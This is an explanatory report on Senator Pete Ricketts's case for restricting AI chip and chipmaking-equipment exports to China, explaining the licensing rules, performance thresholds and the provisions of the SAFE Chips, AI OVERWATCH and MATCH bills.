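# Pete Ricketts on AI competition with China and chip export controls

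## Ricketts's role and the US controls on AI chips

Pete Ricketts is a Republican senator from Nebraska who wants the United States to keep its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. He regards leadership in AI as a strategic contest with the Chinese Communist Party, and several of his bills reflect that view. The executive branch, not Congress, runs the controls from day to day, and since 2022 it has tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again. Ricketts's bills are largely a response to those changes.

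### Ricketts in the Senate

Ricketts, a former governor of Nebraska, entered the Senate by appointment in 2023. In November 2026 he held his seat against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader. *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects* (Hubbard, 2026) described the race as competitive despite the state's conservatism.

Ricketts sits on two Senate committees that deal with issues relevant to chip policy. On the Foreign Relations Committee, he chairs the subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific and International Cybersecurity Policy, where he can call hearings on China and Taiwan. He is also an ordinary member of the Banking Committee, and that seat matters more for legislation. His Senate office's *Ricketts Announces Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* (2025) lists "export promotion and controls" within the Banking Committee's remit. The U.S.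 Senate's committee list also places him on Banking's subcommittee for national security and international trade.

Ricketts will lose the chairmanship of the East Asia subcommittee to a Democrat when the new Congress opens in January 2027, because the majority party holds every committee and subcommittee chair. Democrats made a net gain of four Senate seats in November, enough for a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). They also won the House of Representatives, as KIRO 7's *Election 2026* (2026) reported. Ricketts could stay on as the subcommittee's senior Republican, or "ranking member", who has a say over witnesses but does not set the agenda.

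The handover also puts a deadline on his bills, because a bill that has not become law when a Congress ends lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it. The quickest way to pass them before then is to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, to which members often add other measures. In early December Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, named Ricketts among the senators with export-control provisions in the defence bill and urged the Senate to pass it without delay, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

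### Chips, machines and rented computing power

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of those calculations are multiplications of very large tables of numbers, and a chip that does thousands of calculations at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor doing them one at a time. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Developers connect many thousands of chips in data centres. "Compute" means the total processing power available to a developer.

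David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, thinks compute is likely to decide who leads in AI. Talent, money, energy and data also matter, and China has plenty of several of these. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) explained that a developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce AI computing capacity equal to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith advocates tighter controls and the Huawei range is wide, but even its upper end is less than 3% of the American figure. He also pointed out that leaders of Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba,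 Tencent and DeepSeek, have publicly complained of having too few advanced chips.

The US government can try to limit China's compute at three places. The most obvious is the sale of finished chips.

Another is the sale of chipmaking equipment, which US bills call "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" or SME. Feith thinks this may be the most important control, because a purchased chip adds to China's compute today while a purchased machine helps China make its own chips for years. It is also the control the United States is least able to manage alone. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines, and if they keep selling to China, American firms lose the business and China still gets the machines. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control some foreign goods by extending US export controls to items made abroad with American technology, software or components. The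 MATCH Act, one of Ricketts's bills, would use that power if allies did not align their own controls.

Remote access is harder to fit into export law. Through a cloud service, a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia or even Virginia, and get most of the benefit of having the hardware at home without owning or importing it. Export controls traditionally apply when a physical item crosses a border, which doesn't happen in this case.

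Diversion, the resale or smuggling of lawfully exported chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them, undercuts these controls. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The wide range reflects how little anyone can observe directly, but the estimate does suggest that Chinese data centres hold many chips that the rules were meant to keep out.

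### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. A company that wants to sell abroad first looks up its product on the bureau's control list, which lists advanced AI chips under 3A090. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before deciding.

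The rules also set the standard officials use to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an application will almost always fail, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open and BIS can attach conditions. An administration can therefore open the Chinese market to a chip without taking it off the control list, just by changing how officials review the applications. Ricketts's SAFE Chips Act would take away some of that discretion.

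### Measuring the H20 and the H200

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure named total processing performance, or TPP. The formula multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The second factor corrects for number format. Chips process short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, so without this correction a manufacturer's choice of format would change the score. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs at most 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200, designed for customers everywhere, performs about 1,979 trillion, so its score is 15,832, or 6.7 times the H20's.

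Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell is the next generation, and its B200 scores more than twice as high as the H200.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Main US control threshold since 2023 | 4,800 | no limit |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8 |

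The H20 caused a dispute because of its memory bandwidth, shown in the right-hand column. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and TPP does not include it. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's stored numbers, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. For that kind of work, the H20 is much closer to the H200 than the 6.7-fold difference in TPP suggests, though it is a much weaker chip for training. Feith likewise says that the H20's memory bandwidth makes it useful for deploying AI on a large scale.

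### The controls from 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China, covering chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but nearly the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, set the TPP threshold of 4,800, and added limits on a chip's performance relative to its area. A second, lower tier of control began at 2,400. Nvidia then released the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower threshold.

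The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally replace it. According to Feith, this opened an apparently unintended gap. The rule had incorporated the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips that its parent in China could not. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such sales did need a licence.

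Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly over the same period. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and agreed in December to allow the far more powerful H200. BIS implemented the December decision in January 2026 by moving chips below the ceiling in the table from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips travelled to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. This arrangement "infuriated China hawks", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

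China had received no H200s as of April 2026. Feith thought Beijing's reluctance might explain this as well as American strictness did, since some officials there wanted Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Larger deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, began in August after China had started granting its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed his staff to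 speed up approvals.

The controls addressed remote access last, through a rule on overseas data centres that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 and that took effect on 19 November. Days before the rule was issued, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. BIS (2026) described the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

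The rule regulates cloud services indirectly, through the hardware, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A large training run uses many times that number, so the threshold should catch companies building frontier models but leaves room for modest commercial customers. Data centres linked closely enough to work as one are counted together, and an operator cannot avoid the rule by buying chips for one purpose and later switching them to another.

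The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies there. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes the rule's explanation that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the older licence requirements.

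### Licensing for China in December 2026

The most advanced American chips, including Blackwell, remain off limits to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in its third quarter and then chose to stop shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company's forecasts no longer included such sales. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists no change to case-by-case review for the H200, a Hopper chip, so Nvidia could apparently still apply to sell it in China.

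Data centres that already provided significant remote compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and may revise the rule afterwards. The new Congress will be sitting by then. The current controls on chips for China, from the 2023 threshold to the new data-centre rule, are all regulations that this administration or a later one could rewrite without a vote in Congress.

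## His argument: AI leadership, China's military and Taiwan

Ricketts wants Congress to write limits on chip sales into law because he thinks the United States could lose its lead in AI without them. He made the case most fully in December 2025. On 2 December he chaired a hearing of his East Asia subcommittee on China's challenge to American AI leadership. Two days later he introduced the SAFE Chips Act with Chris Coons of Delaware, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. In June 2026 he made a similar case for controlling the machines that make chips.

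### The argument step by step

1. The country that leads in AI will shape the world order. At the December hearing Ricketts said that American leadership "benefits the free world", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.
2. China would use that position badly. He told the same hearing that China would reshape the global system with "authoritarian values". In June 2026 he told the Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese dominance in AI would be "very bad" for the United States and the world, as his office's *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026) records.
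3. The United States is ahead mainly because it has more compute. On 4 December 2025 he put the American lead down "in large part to our dominance of global compute power", in his office's *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025).
4. Compute depends on advanced chips, and "the best AI chips are made by American companies" (same statement).
5. The United States can therefore protect its lead by refusing to sell. "Denying Beijing access to these AI chips is essential to our national security," he said, and he predicted that American companies would then "widen our compute lead exponentially".

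The conclusion also holds only if China cannot get comparable chips elsewhere and more compute leads to better AI. His office addressed the supply of chips in its background note to the bill, describing China as "unable to produce the quality and quantity of AI chips it needs to compete" and reliant on smuggled or lawfully imported ones.

The same note called the contest "zero-sum", meaning that one country can gain only what the other loses. This fits Ricketts's view of Beijing's aims. In his weekly column *Stop Communist Spying, Deter Chinese Aggression* (2026), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wants to replace the United States "as the sole global ...". He has also compared the AI contest to the space race, according to *Ricketts Leads Senate Hearing on AI Leadership and Challenges from Communist China* (2025), Quiver Quantitative's automated summary of his press release on the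 hearing. The comparison conveys how much he thinks is at stake, but it doesn't fit chip controls well. The Soviet Union built its own rockets, whereas Chinese companies have trained many of their models on American chips, which gives Washington its leverage over them.

AI also has no obvious finishing line like a Moon landing, and China may not be pursuing the same goal as the United States. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If he is right, China could achieve much of what it wants with chips that are good but not the best. Ricketts cares about the use of AI as well as its frontier. His office wrote that the United States must win the race to deploy its "full AI tech stack", from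 chips to applications, around the world. Denying China the best chips would do less to decide that race than the race to build the most advanced AI.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued at the hearing that Chinese leadership in AI would spread authoritarian values because the country whose AI infrastructure is most widely adopted will influence how AI develops everywhere. He pointed to China's mass surveillance in Xinjiang and its exports of authoritarian technology. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones and so stands to gain from the controls he recommended. His argument is plausible, but chip controls address only part of the problem, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and a company in Brazil or Kenya can run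 them on American chips.

Ricketts supports denying China advanced chips, but in a mid-2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he and four other Republican senators wrote that the United States also had to let its companies "compete quickly in the global marketplace". In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Ricketts, Colleagues Call for a Stable Regulatory Environment*, they warned that losing the lead could put Americans at China's mercy in cryptography, new medicines and advanced defence materials. Ricketts had opposed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule because its tiers and caps restricted sales to friendly countries, which might then turn to China. He preferred customer checks and security controls on technology designed to train frontier models, while letting other American technology be exported freely. At a Washington technology fair, he presented the contest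 with China as a test of free enterprise against central planning, according to his office's *Ricketts at AI+ Expo*.

The two halves conflict somewhat. The more chips American companies sell in Southeast Asia, the more there are for smugglers to divert and for Chinese companies to rent. Ending the Diffusion Rule, as Ricketts had urged, also opened the gap for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though the senators' letter did ask for a quick replacement.

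### What the Chinese military wants with chips

Ricketts's own statements about military use are general. In its note to the SAFE Chips Act, his office predicted that AI would drive "the next industrial and military revolution" and described it as a core element of China's military modernisation. The office also cited Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese policy of channelling civilian technology to the armed forces. Under that policy, an internet company may use the chips it buys to develop a model that the military later adopts, so checking that the buyer is a civilian business offers little protection.

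Mulvenon (2025), an intelligence specialist at Pamir Consulting, testified at the December hearing that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to go from an "informatized" force, which uses information technology, to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI operates that technology faster than people could. The PLA is building its main command systems around AI, which requires vast numbers of chips. The uses he listed include command and control, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. The PLA believes these systems will be critical to defeating the "strong enemy", its term for the United States.

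Mulvenon said open sources show the PLA already designing American technology into its systems because it performs better and uses less power than Chinese equivalents. He said industry leaders were therefore wrong to argue, as they often do, that the PLA does not need American chips or would not risk depending on them. *The New York Times* similarly reported in June 2026 that the Chinese military had been "openly seeking" Nvidia's chips since 2019, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has dismissed worries about military use as overblown.

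This is good evidence that the PLA wants American chips, but much weaker evidence of how far it would fall behind without them. A command system might need thousands of chips, while the largest training clusters use hundreds of thousands, and a determined military could probably get thousands from Huawei or smugglers. Mulvenon himself thought that reports of widespread smuggling undercut the idea that the PLA lacked steady access to the most advanced chips, and he saw this as a reason to enforce the controls properly. But it also suggests that the controls have so far done little to stop the PLA, the buyer Ricketts worries about most, and that they mainly affect the total compute available to Chinese developers.

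On 3 December 2026, Huang, back in his job after a brief absence, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the law. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that Ricketts answered, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Ricketts had been asking whether Huang misled Nvidia's board about his personal relationships, and he wanted the committee to subpoena the board's members. He also told Huang "you don't have credibility", which Dunker (2026) quoted in the headline of his *Lincoln Journal Star* report. The hearing strengthened Ricketts's claim that China relies on smuggled chips, but his exchange with Huang added little about how China's military uses them.

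Chip controls do not cover some military and intelligence uses of AI. Chhabra told the December 2025 hearing that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. Keeping chips out of China would not have stopped the hackers, because they were using an American model over the internet. Chhabra proposed separate limits on access to models.

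Weapons can also carry small processors. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, according to a *Kyiv Post* report cited by Talking Points Memo. The Jetson is a compact computer for robots and drones, far weaker than the H20, and a limit on data-centre chips would not keep it out of a missile. Nvidia said it did not sell the line in Russia but that resellers offered it.

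Controls on chipmaking equipment also matter militarily, because Washington could not control which Chinese-made chips went to the PLA. MeriTalk reported that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the December hearing that China can design decent chips but cannot make them, and that this "entirely hinges" on keeping the equipment out of China. The hardest machine to replace uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and China cannot legally buy it. Chhabra pointed out that buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but that a full set of production machines is exceptionally difficult to reproduce.

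At the June 2026 hearing where Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified, Ricketts called chipmaking equipment "critical to winning this competition" and promoted his MATCH Act, which targets "chokepoint" machines that China cannot build.

### Taiwan

Ricketts visited Taiwan and the Philippines in April 2025 and talked with leaders in both about how to resist Chinese aggression. He wrote afterwards in *Working Hard for Nebraska* (Ricketts, 2025) that Xi Jinping wanted China to be the world's dominating power by 2049, and that China's military build-up was meant to make everyone "bend to its will". So he supports Taiwan because of the same rivalry that makes him want the US to win in AI.

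His legislation on Taiwan concentrates on helping the island hold out against China. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so China could try to force it to submit by stopping ships, without invading. In 2025, Ricketts and Coons introduced the Taiwan Energy Security and Anti-Embargo Act, which would promote sales of American natural gas to Taiwan, help it protect its energy network and allow the US government to insure ships that supply the island. The two senators also sponsored the PORCUPINE Act, which would speed up arms sales to Taiwan.

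Ricketts returned in June 2026 from the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. In *Securing Our Nation for the Next 250 Years*, Ricketts (2026) called for a broader set of measures to deter China: a stronger American defence industry, closer military cooperation in the Indo-Pacific and more support for partners facing Chinese aggression or economic coercion. He discussed the AI race and the MATCH Act as a separate task at the end of the column, and did not mention Taiwan by name.

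Chips and Taiwan are closely connected, most obviously through the factories. Ricketts says that American companies make the best AI chips, but he does not mention TSMC's part in manufacturing them. Chhabra told the December hearing that production was "predominantly in Taiwan", with some now in the United States. The compute lead that Ricketts wants to protect therefore depends on an island that China claims and might blockade. This would be a powerful argument for his Taiwan policy, since chip factories use a lot of electricity and his energy bill would help keep them running. He did not make that argument in his statement on the SAFE Chips Act or in the June column.

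AI could also help China in a war over Taiwan by speeding up the surveillance and targeting its forces would need to find and hit ships and aircraft coming to the island's aid. In his opening statement, Mulvenon discussed those capabilities and named the United States as the enemy they were meant for, but he didn't mention Taiwan. Ricketts spoke only of military modernisation. Connecting their remarks to Taiwan is an inference, though a reasonable one, because Taiwan is the most likely place for the two countries to fight.

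Mulvenon said that proper enforcement of the controls, along with allied cooperation and industrial planning, could still bring "effective deterrence against the Chinese military". Chhabra warned that the United States could run out of critical munitions within weeks, and wanted AI to help its defence industry catch up. Ricketts wants both to deter China and to deny it chips. Denying chips would support deterrence if Chinese leaders with less confidence in their command systems were less willing to attack, but he did not make this connection explicit in those December and June statements.

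Chip controls might also make deterrence harder. As long as Chinese companies depend on chips from Taiwan, a war that wrecked the factories there would hurt China as well as the United States. The more Washington cuts China off from those chips, the less China would lose in such a war. This effect may well be small, because Chinese leaders would probably decide on war for political and military reasons, but anyone who claims that chip controls protect Taiwan has to account for it.

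### How large the compute gap is

The evidence supports Ricketts's claim that China makes far fewer advanced chips. At the December 2025 hearing, Coons cited Lutnick's testimony that China could produce only 200,000 a year, and compared this with more than 10 million from American and allied companies (the full remarks are in his office's *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*). China's output would be about 2% of that total, before accounting for quality. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best. He also estimated a roughly hundredfold gap in numbers, but he relied partly on Lutnick's testimony, so his estimate is not independent confirmation.

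Production figures exaggerate the gap in compute, though, because Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. David Feith's figures allow a rough correction. If smuggled chips were a third of the compute in China, as his median estimate implies, the country had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The American output he cited for 2026 would be around seven times that, counting each B300 as more than two H100s. American companies sell many of their chips abroad, but the gap remains wide even after a generous allowance for error.

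Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figure compares two sites, not the countries' total compute, but the capacity of a single site matters for the biggest training runs, which are easiest to carry out in one place.

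China has ample electricity for AI. Chhabra testified that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Cheap, plentiful power lets developers make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but only if Huawei can make enough.

The best evidence against Ricketts concerns the quality of Chinese chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). A leading Chinese developer can evidently serve users on Chinese hardware, but serving a finished model is less demanding than training a new one. The announcement also gives no reason to think that Huawei has closed the gap in quantity. Ricketts's claim that China cannot make good enough chips now looks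 too broad for everyday use of AI, but his claim that it cannot make enough of them still holds.

### Whether more compute has meant better models

America's lead in AI models is much narrower than its lead in compute. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in 2026 that a Commerce Department analysis had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. The historian Chris Miller, a witness at Ricketts's hearing, said that Chinese engineers could devise models "almost as good" as American ones. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Miller thought the excitement over DeepSeek's earlier R1 model was overdone but judged Chinese capabilities "highly competitive in many spheres".

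Such a large advantage in compute might give a lead of only a few months, for several reasons. Each further improvement in a model tends to take several times as much compute as the last, so a tenfold advantage does not make a model ten times better. Research ideas also spread quickly. And Chinese laboratories use distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one, to get some of the benefit of American spending without matching it. Chhabra told the hearing that they do this to stay "right on our heels".

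None of this shows that the controls have failed. Chinese models might have matched or passed American ones if Chinese companies had been free to buy all the chips they wanted, though nobody can test this. But the record so far supports the view that the United States has kept a lead in models that China could close within a year if American progress stalled. That is a more modest claim than Ricketts's, which is that the lead is growing exponentially.

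The value of an eight-month lead depends on how fast AI improves and on what a government does with the time. In cyber operations, even a short lead could let defenders find and repair weaknesses before an attacker has a model that can exploit them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

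## What his bills would do, and the objections of US allies

Ricketts leads two bills that would put his argument into law. The SAFE Chips Act covers finished chips, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them. He also cosponsors Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, which takes a different approach to finished chips. In early December 2026, MATCH and OVERWATCH were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Reports did not name SAFE among the measures in that bill.

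### The SAFE Chips Act

The central rule of the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* would make the Secretary of Commerce require a licence for any advanced AI chip going to a "foreign adversary country" and deny every application, with no waivers. Those countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule would also apply to buyers elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could not buy the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

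A chip counts as advanced if it is on the existing control list, if it closely resembles one that is, or if it reaches any of these limits:

- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of 1,100 gigabytes per second
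- memory and interconnect bandwidth adding up to 5,000 gigabytes per second

The limits on TPP and density follow the 2023 rules, and the bandwidth limits cover what TPP does not measure. Because the statute would set all these limits, BIS could not lift the restrictions on a chip just by taking it off the control list. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres would be exempt.

The bill's denials have no end date, although summaries often call it a 30-month ban. After 30 months, the Secretary may raise or lower the limits if a majority of the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments, votes for the change. Two congressional committees must also be briefed at least 30 days beforehand. The briefing must cover how the resulting sales would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military. Congress does not get a vote, so a Secretary who wanted to allow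 sales of the H200 could eventually raise the limits above it and revise the control list to match. If the bill became law in December 2026, this could happen no earlier than June 2029, after President Trump's term ends.

SAFE would not stop remote access, because it covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a country.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists Ricketts among five cosponsors, three of them Democrats. The bill sorts chips into two tiers.

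As introduced, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require Commerce to deny every licence for the upper tier of "restricted" chips, mainly those with a TPP of 21,000 or more. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, gives Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips as an example.

The lower tier covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or memory bandwidth of only 1,400 gigabytes per second. Commerce could license these, but it would have to send Congress the application and several certifications at least 30 days beforehand. Officials would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly. They would also have to certify that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips or erode the US lead in installed computing power. If the buyer's country practises military-civil fusion, they would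 have to explain how the licence conditions deal with it. Anyone who accepts Ricketts's account of that policy would find this very hard to certify.

Chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 fall into the upper tier at a TPP of just 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20. Oddly, it could also put a new chip weaker than the H200 off limits while the H200 remained eligible for a licence.

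The bill would cancel existing licences for both tiers and require Commerce to deny new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill as introduced sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten or prolong the freeze by choosing when to deliver it. In line with Ricketts's support for selling freely to friendly countries, the bill would also let trusted American companies ship chips without a licence to data centres they control in most other countries, provided they keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

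The version in the defence bill is weaker in one respect, its duration. In May the sponsors promised to keep the best chips from adversaries "under any circumstances", and the text had no end date. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks's office, described an 18-month prohibition. If the 18 months began in December 2026, the prohibition would end in June 2028, while the current administration is still in office.

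The 30-day review may also give Congress less power than it appears to. The Senate bill as introduced gives Congress notice but no special procedure for blocking a sale, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law within the 30 days, and the president could veto it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) nonetheless described the review as a window in which Congress could block licences, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* made a similar point about an earlier House version.

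### An H20, an H200 and a Blackwell chip

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell data-centre chips to a Chinese internet company. The table shows the outcome under each bill as introduced.

| Chip | SAFE | OVERWATCH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | No mandatory denial; BIS decides under its own rules | Denial during the initial freeze, then a possible licence after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| H200 | Denial | Same as the H20 |
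| B200 (Blackwell) | Denial | Denial (for 18 months in the defence-bill version) |

The H20 falls below every numerical limit in SAFE. Its TPP is 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 against 3.2. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second against 4,100, and its interconnect bandwidth is 900 against 1,100. The two bandwidths total 4,900 against a limit of 5,000. These narrow margins suggest that the drafters set the limits to exclude the H20, though an official might still try to control it under the clause on chips that resemble controlled ones. OVERWATCH clearly covers the H20, which has nearly three times the memory bandwidth that puts a chip in the lower tier.

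The H200's TPP of 15,832 is more than three times SAFE's main limit, so Commerce would have to refuse an export license. OVERWATCH is less strict on the H200 because the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its density of about 19 is below the upper tier's alternative limit of 21, and Nvidia was selling it well before 2026. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds the limits in both bills.

Ricketts's bill, SAFE, is therefore looser than OVERWATCH on the H20 but much stricter on the H200, which the administration decided to let China buy. Banks's office describes OVERWATCH as writing the existing H200 rule into law. If OVERWATCH passes and SAFE does not, Ricketts will have helped secure a ban on Blackwell chips, but the H200 sales that SAFE would have stopped will still be allowed.

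### The MATCH Act

Ricketts introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, on 13 April 2026. In his office's *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), he called the existing controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing evades through front companies. He also complained that American rules on equipment are stricter than allies' rules.

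The bill addresses the first complaint by controlling "chokepoint" equipment for every buyer in China. A machine or component qualifies if China and the other countries of concern cannot make enough of it to meet 75% of their own demand, at a quality that leading chipmakers elsewhere would accept. Some tools are listed from the start, most importantly deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin layer of water. They are a generation behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt.

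A stricter rule would apply to five Chinese companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. It would bar their chip factories from receiving almost anything covered by US export law, including spare parts. The rule would also cover their subsidiaries and affiliates, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and companies with joint development agreements with any of them. That last category could include companies that share only one project with Huawei.

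Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls:

1. Talks begin at once. Within 60 days the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories concerned, and within 90 days they brief Congress on progress.
2. By day 150 Commerce applies the controls to American equipment. For each allied supplier, the two departments certify either that it has matched the controls or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm US security.
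3. The departments may extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agree and the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce must impose the controls on that country's exports itself.

If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, the first deadline would fall in mid-May 2027 and the extended one in mid-August.

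The last step relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule and goes further than American rules usually do. Foreign goods can normally go to China free of US control if American content makes up no more than 25% of their value. Under MATCH, any American content would bring a machine under US control. So would a chip inside it that was presumably made with American technology, and every modern chipmaking tool probably contains one. Commerce could also cut off essential components instead of controlling the finished machine. It could lift the controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls.

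All of this depends on the two departments certifying that an ally has fallen short. An administration could avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government by deciding that weaker Dutch rules had "the same practical effect". Ricketts's bill limits the time for diplomacy more strictly than it limits officials' discretion in judging the result.

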